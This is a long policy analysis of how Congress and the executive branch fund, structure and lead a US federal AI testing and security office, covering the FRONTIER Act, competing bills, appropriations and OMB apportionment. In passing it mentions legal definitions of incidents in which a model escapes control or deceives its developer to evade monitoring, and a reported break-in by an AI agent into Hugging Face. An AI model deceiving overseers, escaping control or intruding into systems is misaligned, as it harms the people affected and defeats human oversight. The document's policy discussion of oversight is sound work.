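# Funding and leading a federal AI security office

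## The existing testing center and the office Congress may create

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small center in the Department of Commerce. The center, whose name has changed twice, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. It works by agreement with the companies that build the models and has no power to order them to do anything. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would bring such power into the department. The bill would make a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for writing and running federal rules for the largest developers.

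Either body needs money, staff and a head. Congress can fund the office year by year, let it charge the companies, and leave much to the president and the Secretary of Commerce. Congress can also decide who picks the head and who can dismiss that person. These choices affect how long an office lasts after its founders leave, and whether its technical staff can publish a finding that a politician or a developer dislikes.

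### What the center does and why it cannot regulate

A testing office tries to find out what a model can do, either before its release or soon after. The developer gives the testers access to the model. They test it on tasks in areas where misuse would do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and they attack its safeguards to see which attacks succeed (known as red-teaming). The testers then report to the developer and to other parts of government, and they turn their methods into guidance for others.

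The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the name CAISI, charged the center with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The statement limited this work to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also compares American and foreign systems, looks for backdoors in the foreign ones, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

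The center's testing is voluntary because Congress has passed no law giving the center power over AI developers. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and standards. A president can use an executive order to direct the work of federal employees, but cannot use one to impose new duties on a private company unless Congress has already given the executive branch power to do so. The center has no rules for developers, so a developer can decline to hand over a model without breaking any.

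The present administration has not sought to change this either. Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming as a turn away from regulation: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI security. Under it, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

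The center's name changed a second time, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026. That September, Trump had directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes the move as a response to what he saw as a branding problem. The instruction, Executive Order 14434, applied well beyond Commerce. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office took a new name on 13 November while its programs carried on as before. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order covers official communications and other documents that are not statutes. An office has some protection against such an order if Congress has written its name into law, but the center had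 no such protection for its name and has none for its functions.

### Where an office gets its money and its powers

People often confuse authorizations with appropriations. An *authorization* is a law that permits a program and may name a sum for it, but it provides no money. An *appropriation* is a law that lets an agency commit and spend money from the Treasury. A program can therefore be authorized to receive $100 million and still have no money for salaries.

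*Fee authority* is a statutory power to charge the firms that an office regulates. It does not always include the power to spend the fees. *Executive discretion* is the freedom that the law leaves the president and his appointees to decide such matters as how to divide a lump sum among programs, where in a department to put an office, what to call it, and whom to assign to it. A *political appointment* is a post that the president or a department head fills by choice, outside the competitive hiring that governs career civil servants. The holder usually leaves when the administration does, or earlier.

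Congress has funded the center through appropriations, and executive branch officials have decided most other matters, including its two new names. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it, and register with the Under Secretary. *Very large* developers, those with gross revenues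 above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed private body.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons help that goes beyond what is publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

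The Under Secretary would be responsible for nearly all the administrative work, and five parts of it would be due 180 days after enactment. Three are sets of regulations, which would specify the minimum contents of a risk framework, govern the licensing and oversight of the private assessors, and establish when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to require fresh disclosure. The other two are confidential channels, one for reports of safety incidents and one for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk. The regulations would have to go through the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with reasons. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, all five parts would be due by 30 June.

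The licensing task is the most technically demanding. The bill calls the private assessors *independent verification organizations*. An applicant submits a plan that describes its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date as models change, and who will do the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must later revoke the license if, among other things, the assessor loses that independence or its methods become obsolete. The office therefore needs someone who can tell when a method for testing frontier models has become obsolete, and few people outside the field can do that.

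A licensed assessor would report on its client, the developer, at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer had no chance to soften the findings before the government saw them. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, and would rule within 30 days on complaints that a developer had blacked out too much of the public version.

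Two provisions make the quality of the licensing more important than it may seem. First, the FRONTIER Act gives licensed assessors immunity from claims over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Because this rules out most private suits, the threat of losing the license becomes the main deterrent to carelessness. Second, a very large developer must engage an assessor within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client (or within 90 days of reaching the size threshold, if that is later). If the Under Secretary never licenses anyone, the year never starts. An office without staff would therefore delay the strictest part of the law for the biggest companies without anyone breaking a rule.

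Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that private assessors can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. He seems right about clearances, at least for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The FRONTIER Act's drafters also appear to have had doubts about capacity, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report each year on whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent of the industry.

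The office would receive incident reports from the start. A developer would have 72 hours to report a *critical safety incident* once it has good reason to believe one has happened. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control over a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from developers and could review those from the public. Large developers would also send a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The office would therefore have a regular load of quarterly summaries and six-monthly assessments, plus incident reports whose number depends on how often incidents occur, which it cannot control.

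The bill limits the Under Secretary's powers. Only the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order, the strongest power in the bill, which can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Under Secretary can raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that bring companies under the law. None of the duties described above requires the Under Secretary's staff to test a model. The office would read documents, issue licenses and make rules, and the assessors, auditors and developers would examine the models.

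The FRONTIER Act has no section establishing the office. The post appears in a single definition, which adds only that the Secretary appoints its holder. The bill authorizes no money and gives no special authority to hire technical staff, and its fee clause covers only the cost of running the register of developers. It does not mention the existing testing center.

Committee boundaries may explain the omissions better than haste does. The text did need another revision, since several of the bill's cross-references point to lettered subsections of section 2, where the definitions are numbered. But an earlier draft by the same sponsors had all of these provisions, so the omissions look too large to be slips. That draft sent the center's annual report to the House Science Committee, which approved a separate bill for the center in June. The FRONTIER Act sends the report on the market for assessors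 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte may have divided the package so that each committee could handle its own part, with the clauses on money and hiring going to Science. If so, this left a gap, because the Science bill authorizes money for the center, while the duties belong to an Under Secretary with no stated connection to it.

The office could still exist despite the gap, because Congress can appropriate money without a prior authorization and the Secretary could lend the Under Secretary people and funds from elsewhere in the department. But the office's size, place in the department and technical strength would then depend on executive discretion, as the center's have since 2023.

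### Three bills that keep the center

The earlier draft, dated 2 June 2026, is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also by Obernolte and Trahan. It would write the center into law under a director appointed by the Secretary and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. The center could also charge fees and spend them, and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. It would have 27 tasks, ranging from advising on computer chips to licensing the same kind of private assessor that appears in the FRONTIER Act. The whole section would expire three years after enactment.

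The draft also shows how much delay the FRONTIER Act's silence about the office could cause. It gives the Secretary 60 days to establish the center and three more months to appoint the director. If choosing an Under Secretary also took about five months, about one month of the 180 days would remain for all five of the tasks due by then. A determined Secretary could move faster, and the existing center already has staff who could begin on the rules.

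It is unclear whether one body should both test by agreement and regulate. The Great American AI Act draft exempts information that companies provide to the center from public disclosure, and it bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. This protection suits a voluntary tester, since a company will show more to an office that cannot punish it. It fits poorly with the center's other role under the draft, in which the director receives audit reports and refers violations to the Attorney General. Read literally, the protection could cover some of the material that those referrals depend on. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by assigning regulation to a separate body, but that regulator would start without the testers' experience, and the bill does not require the two to work together.

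The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, whose official short title is the AI Security and Innovation Act. Accounts of the bill's name differ, and the different names in its text make it easy to confuse. The main section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is headed "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability" and creates a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but a clerical clause at the end still lists the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". The text, dated 16 June, has a blank where the bill number should be, but its dollar amounts and the center's new name match the bill that Roll Call describes.

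H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep the center inside NIST and keep its testing voluntary. It denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director could make agreements with developers for evaluations, including classified ones, and could choose whether to publish the results, but would need a developer's consent to publish information that came from that developer. This requirement would seriously limit the center's technical independence, since most of what testers learn about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 but expires five years after enactment, so if it became law in December 2026, it would lapse about two months into fiscal 2032. It also invites the Secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department.

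The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte, its sponsor, thought $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he conceded that nobody could yet know how much the center would need, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later. So the two House figures differ more because the decision was postponed than because members disagreed about the center's worth.

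In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952 on 26 February 2026 with Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would have the director of NIST set up the center within 90 days to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Like H.R. 9363, it would give the center no power over developers. None of the three measures uses the center's current name.

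### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No version has become law. The table gives the latest formal step for each.

| Measure | Body | Power over developers | Latest formal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary for AI Security | Rules, registration, licensing of assessors | Introduction in the House, 23 July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | The center, under the Commerce Secretary | Licensing of assessors, with rules by the Secretary | None; a discussion draft of June 2026 |
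| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The center, inside NIST | None | House Science Committee approval, 25 June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | The center, inside NIST | None | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) in September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted new language on keeping models contained, after an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had come out of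 committee, but the House had taken up none of them on the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The sponsors are now rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. The article describes the revision's treatment of state law, and it is still unclear whether the new text will also give the Under Secretary an office, a budget or hiring power. The same outlet's reports from late November mention no committee vote on the bill and no Senate companion.

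The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced, draws on the June draft but omits its provisions to establish and fund CAISI. Some reports make the center's prospects look more settled than they are. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, states that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress opens, and that it would establish CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but those terms come from the June draft.

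Other members would put the work elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu of California, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing. Under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, Commerce would write the regulations, but the National Security Agency would carry out mandatory reviews and tests of models before release.

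Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee, so June's unanimous vote on H.R. 9363 would carry no legal weight. Democrats will also have taken control of both chambers, with majorities that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but it calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign it (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

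## How annual appropriations turn authorized sums into money

These bills only authorize sums. Congress provides the money through a second law, which different committees write and which Congress is supposed to pass every year before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee divides the work among twelve subcommittees. The subcommittee for Commerce, Justice and Science handles the center's money, and its bill also funds the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the National Weather Service. For fiscal 2026 that bill came to about $78 billion, and the center's share was about 13 cents of every $1,000.

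### How the fiscal 2026 money reached the center

The annual appropriations process begins with a White House request. For fiscal 2026, MeriTalk reported, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST by $325 million from its 2025 level. A House subcommittee instead proposed $1.28 billion, an increase of nearly $123 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.605 billion. Negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise on 5 January 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The Senate voted on 15 January, three and a half months into the fiscal year the bill funded.

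The compromise gave NIST $1.85 billion, more than either chamber had first proposed, but little of the increase was for NIST's own work. About $663 million went to one-time projects requested by individual members of Congress, according to figures in the House Science Committee's hearing charter *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Excluding those projects, NIST received about $1.18 billion, roughly 2 percent more than in 2025.

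An appropriations act divides an agency's money into accounts. The center has no account of its own and draws on the largest of NIST's three, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which received $1.25 billion and also supports the laboratories. The center's share appears only in the *report language*, the instructions Congress prints beside an appropriations act to divide a larger sum among programs. For fiscal 2026, these instructions are in the negotiators' joint explanatory statement, which assigns "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million to expanding NIST's AI work through the center. In a letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories treat the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

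"No less than" means NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI measurement. "Up to" allows it to spend as much as $10 million through the center but does not guarantee the center any money. NIST could have spent the whole $55 million in its ordinary laboratories and still complied.

### Whether NIST must follow the report language

When an act appropriates a lump sum, an agency may generally divide it as it sees fit unless the act fixes the division. Instructions in an accompanying document become law only if the act adopts them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), which is still a bill, would give NIST $1 billion for research. It would require that $274.6 million of this go to particular projects in the amounts listed in a named table in the committee's report, which would give the table legal force. The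 NIST paragraphs contain no such requirement for AI or the center. If Congress enacted them in this form, a project that a member had requested for a university would have a firmer claim on the money than the federal testing of frontier models.

The fiscal 2026 report language still has some force. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies are instructed to follow both the act and the explanatory statement. They also need the committees' approval before they reduce a listed program or *reprogram* its money (move it to another program in the same account), and they must submit a spending plan within 45 days of enactment. These controls protect the $55 million floor well but the center less so, because the center's funding has a ceiling and no minimum that NIST must spend.

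The spending plan may protect the center better than the report language does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, explains that an agency's plan sets the baseline for judging later transfers. If the same reading holds for Commerce, then once NIST has written $10 million for the center into its plan, it would need the committees' consent to take some of that away. But NIST chooses the figure, and it has a practical reason to choose one that the appropriators will accept, since they also write its budget the following year. Even then, the White House budget office can delay or withhold money that Congress has enacted.

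### What the center has asked for and received

The center has had $10 million in each of three fiscal years, 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The original White House request for fiscal 2024 could not have included it, because the center did not yet exist when that request went to Congress. For fiscal 2025 Congress never finished a regular Commerce bill and passed a continuing resolution for the whole year, which largely carries the previous year's sums forward. For fiscal 2026 Congress chose the figure afresh and arrived at the same one. (With a loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, the center had about $15 million to spend in 2026, by the estimate in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.)

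The White House request for fiscal 2027 breaks with this pattern. It would cut NIST by more than half, to $853.9 million, while raising the center to $27 million. About two-thirds of the cut comes from dropping the members' one-time projects, so it conflicts less with the center's increase than it seems to. The House Science Committee's charter divides the center's $16 million increase into about $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. The request also includes 34 new positions for AI work.

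Neither chamber's spending bill for fiscal 2027 has become law. The table compares NIST's totals at each stage with those of the year before.

| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request | About $0.83 billion | $0.85 billion |
| House bill | $1.28 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Senate bill | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Final act | $1.85 billion | None as of 30 November 2026 |

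The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). After members' projects are subtracted, the bill leaves about $725 million in the research account, compared with about $844 million in fiscal 2026. Any increase for the center would therefore come from a smaller pool and reduce the laboratories' funding by the same amount. The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a draft that the committee released on 12 November. Neither bill's total for NIST determines the center's share.

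### The stopgap now in force

The center is operating under a continuing resolution, which funds most programs at fiscal 2026 rates through 11 December. The Senate passed it on 8 August by 90 votes to 6, the House followed by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline*. If NIST divides its funding as it did last year, the center can spend about $2 million in the ten weeks the resolution covers. It would have had more than $5 million for the same period at the rate in the White House request.

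By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports. The Commerce bill is not one of the three. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists them as the bills for agriculture, military construction and veterans, and national security and the State Department. The White House budget office has already sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, which would run to 31 March 2027. The requests that Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes are mostly for large defense programs, including submarines and missile defense, along with NASA's return to the Moon.

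A delay until March would leave the decision to the incoming Democratic majorities. Senator Patty Murray, who is in line to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, prefers to wait. Her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, would rather pass the uncontroversial bills now and extend the rest. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that hundreds of billions of dollars separate the parties' spending totals, and some Democrats also want the next stopgap to restrict funding for the war in Iran. The center's proposed $16 million increase appears to have few opponents, but it has to wait until the parties settle these disputes, which are unrelated to AI.

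### Why H.R. 9363 contains $20 million

At a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the center could "benefit from more resources". But Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, authorizes $20 million.

Obernolte said he withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody could yet know the right sum, according to FedScoop. Transformer cites two unnamed people familiar with the discussions who attribute the lower figure to a procedural rule. They say that the House Appropriations Committee caps what an introduced bill may authorize, that the cap for the center was $20 million, and that the rule stopped amendments before anyone could formally introduce them.

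The last part conflicts with Roll Call's account of the session, in which Obernolte did offer an amendment. Transformer's sources may have had other amendments in mind, but they cannot be right about this one. The claim that there was a ceiling is harder to dismiss. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He could equally have meant that a higher number would break a rule or that he expected trouble on the House floor.

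Uncertainty about the sum does not explain much by itself. Obernolte and Trahan had put $100 million in their discussion draft only three weeks earlier, when they presumably knew no more about the center's needs. The committee does not seem to have been hostile to the higher figure either, since its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. But Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, again saying the right number was unclear. A dollar ceiling would not obviously have blocked that amendment. No named person has confirmed that a formal rule was behind the $20 million, and the most likely explanation is that the committee put off every dispute that might slow the bill, whether or not such a rule exists.

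Appropriators could give the center $10 million whether Congress authorizes $20 million or $100 million, so the difference matters less than the argument over it suggests. But a low authorization could still do harm by giving opponents of the funding an objection they lack today. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 unchanged, granting the White House's request for $27 million would exceed the authorization by $7 million. House rules let members object to appropriations above an authorized level, though the House often waives those rules.

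### What a new office would receive in its first months

Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 January 2027 that authorizes $100 million a year for an AI security office, and the office takes over the work of a center that had $10 million a year. Suppose also that a continuing resolution provides funding at the previous year's rate from 1 October to 31 March. The resolution would provide $5 million for those six months, while a regular appropriation at the full authorized level would have provided $50 million. The old center would have spent about half of the $5 million before the new office opened, leaving the office roughly $2.5 million to last until April.

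Under a stopgap law, an office with no predecessor could receive nothing because it has no rate from last year to continue. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that these laws also generally restrict new activities unless Congress writes in an exception. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would be in this position. An existing center with new duties could keep testing models but might not be able to spend stopgap money on licensing private assessors, which it has never done. In that case, even the $2.5 million would be of little use for the tasks with deadlines.

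The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would fall on 30 June, and the first 90 days would pass under the stopgap. If Congress passed a regular appropriations act on 31 March and the Commerce Department took 45 days to submit its spending plan before it began to hire, the Under Secretary would have about six weeks to find staff, write three sets of regulations and put them through public comment. The comment period alone commonly takes 30 to 60 days. Under a full-year continuing resolution, regular money could not arrive before October 2027, three months after the deadline.

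H.R. 9363 is easier to carry out with existing funding. It also sets a 180-day deadline for publishing a definition of the "covered frontier systems" that the center will evaluate, but the present staff could write one.

A shutdown might do the center less harm than a long stopgap. The House bill would make NIST's research money available until NIST spends it, and agencies can often keep working through a lapse on unspent money of this kind, although a new office would not have any to draw on.

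Congress can avoid the problem by planning ahead. The stopgap now in force already makes exceptions for disaster relief, wildfire suppression and small business loans, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), and Congress could add one for the new office. Or the law that creates the office could appropriate the first year's money. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains neither provision.

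### What Congress gains from deciding every year

There is a good case for funding an AI office one year at a time. Its staff would have to explain to elected legislators what they tested and why it was worth the cost. Appropriators receive agencies' spending plans before they hold oversight hearings and write the next bill, so they could cut the office's budget or attach conditions if it missed an obvious danger or became too friendly with the developers. Yearly decisions also suit an office whose proper size nobody knows. Obernolte is unsure of the figure, which is a reason to start with a modest sum and revise it.

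Annual appropriations have also protected NIST from cuts sought by the White House. Congress rejected the administration's proposed cuts for fiscal 2026, and both chambers' bills for fiscal 2027 again exceed the president's request.

The center's record offers less support for yearly review. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests became far more capable, and in one of those years Congress relied on the full-year stopgap instead of writing a new Commerce bill. Stopgaps also discourage managers from hiring and making long commitments, as Mondaq notes. That is a serious problem for a testing office, which may need months to recruit a specialist and build a test before it can produce results.

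Annual control also lets appropriators quietly punish the center for an unwelcome finding. They could lower the number after "up to" without disputing the finding or abolishing the center. The White House can use its request in a similar way. In the fiscal 2027 request, the $5 million for research and published evaluations comes with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". If Congress copied those words into the report language, the center's testers would have to decide whether the money was meant for studies of, say, a model's help with bioweapons.

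## Executive control over money and organization

After Congress appropriates money, an agency cannot spend it until the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it. OMB releases the money in portions and can attach conditions to each one. This process, known as *apportionment*, is meant to stop agencies from using up a year's money before the year ends. An official who spends more than OMB has released breaks federal law, so a delay at OMB can stall an office as effectively as a delay in Congress.

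### How NIST received its fiscal 2026 money

Trump signed the act that funds NIST on 23 January 2026. Under OMB's budget manual, agencies automatically get some new money for the first 30 days while they wait for an apportionment. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline*, reports that OMB narrowed this automatic release in 2025 to essential expenses such as salaries. As a result, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still could not spend its new research money on 5 March, 30 days after its own budget became law. It had made about 30 percent as many new awards as by the same point in each of the previous six years, although a shutdown and stopgap funding had already slowed it down.

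Funding for NIST's research account, which contains the center's money, was delayed too. On 21 February OMB (2026) released another 15 days of funding to 16 Commerce Department accounts, including this one. On 6 March it released 15 more days to only three of them, two at NIST and one at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). On 20 March it extended funding for the same three through 10 April. That day OMB approved a separate apportionment for the research account, its first since September 2025. OMB did not single out NIST at the start, but NIST's researchers were among the last in the department to get more than a few weeks' money at a time.

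If the center had $10 million for the year, 15 days of funding came to about $410,000. That would cover the testers' pay, but a manager could hardly sign a year-long computing contract with it. The letters cite a formula in OMB's manual that appears to be the one for automatic releases. If so, they may have allowed little spending beyond salaries anyway.

OMB also reviews agencies' spending plans, and NIST's was due on 9 March. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a briefing by two NIST officials, listed the plan as "under Executive Branch review" on 27 March, and the version updated on 16 June kept that label. If the review was still under way in June, the plan was more than three months late. But the label appears on a calendar of the year's budget steps, so it may only mark when the review took place, and neither version gives a date for the plan's approval.

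The center does not seem to have lost money. The June briefing puts its current funding at $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million in Congress's instructions, and Transformer's two unnamed sources say it kept testing models as before. NIST also began the fiscal year with $75.8 million of uncommitted discretionary money in the research account, according to OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a table of the April apportionment. But these documents would not show whether a contract was late or a recruit was lost.

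The same review has delayed and reduced funding for NOAA, an agency that the White House wants to shrink. In a September 2025 letter, Senators Chris Van Hollen and Adam Schiff complained that OMB had approved NOAA's spending plan only in August, near the end of the fiscal year, and at $246 million below what Congress had appropriated (Senator Schiff's office, 2025). The American Institute of Physics found that the cuts brought NOAA's spending roughly into line with the president's request for the following year, which Congress had not enacted. In April 2026 NOAA paused its grants again until OMB approved a plan. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) reports that a research institute in Boulder, Colorado, told staff they would be furloughed if the money did not come by 15 May.

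OMB similarly withheld NASA money for science missions that the White House had already tried to cancel in its budget request, according to E&E News' *White House withholds NASA science funds*. By contrast, the White House has asked Congress to more than double the center's budget. That support probably explains the center's easy passage through the 2026 review better than any legal protection does, but this president or the next could take a different view.

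### How long the president can withhold money

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated. The Act permits two kinds of withholding. One is a *deferral*, which delays spending, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. The president must report a deferral to Congress and may not use one out of dislike for the program. Deferrals are allowed only to provide for contingencies, to make savings through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows them.

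A *rescission* cancels the money for good, and only Congress can enact one. The president can propose one and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress has not passed a rescission bill by then, he must release the money.

Many appropriations expire on 30 September, so a president who proposes a rescission in late August can hold the money until it is too late to use. People call this a *pocket rescission*, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers it illegal.

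Trump used both versions in 2025. In July Congress approved about $9 billion of cuts he had proposed to foreign aid and public broadcasting, which is how the procedure was meant to work. In late August, with about a month of the fiscal year left, he proposed to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Aid groups sued. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case went on. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the Act barred the groups' suit. The Court did not decide whether the tactic was lawful, and the fiscal year ended four days later, after which a ruling could do little for the programs.

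If private groups cannot sue, enforcement depends heavily on the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. The Act lets the Comptroller General sue to have money released, but GAO filed only one such suit in the Act's first fifty years. GAO can also issue legal decisions, as it did in August 2025 when it found that NIH had broken the Act by withholding research grants. These decisions embarrass an agency but do not force it to spend the money. OMB can also avoid the Act's reporting rules by describing a delay as ordinary program management, which is easy to do when the delay is a slow review of a spending plan. GAO accepts this description when the reasons are genuine.

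The 2026 spending fights had mixed results. OMB withheld money from the Education Department's research arm for months, but the department still spent the full amount, more than $170 million, before it expired on 30 September, according to *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), however, withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about one-fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), which cites the New York Times. In January, Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists had praised the 2026 spending bills in FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* for "meaningful guardrails" that would keep science money on its intended purpose, but those guardrails did not prevent the withholding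 at NSF.

### What the Act protects at the center

The center is fairly safe from a pocket rescission. OMB's code for NIST's research account contains an X, which under Treasury convention means the money does not expire. A rescission proposal in late August could delay the money for 45 days, but the president would then have to release it, and NIST could still spend it. A new office with one-year money would not have this protection.

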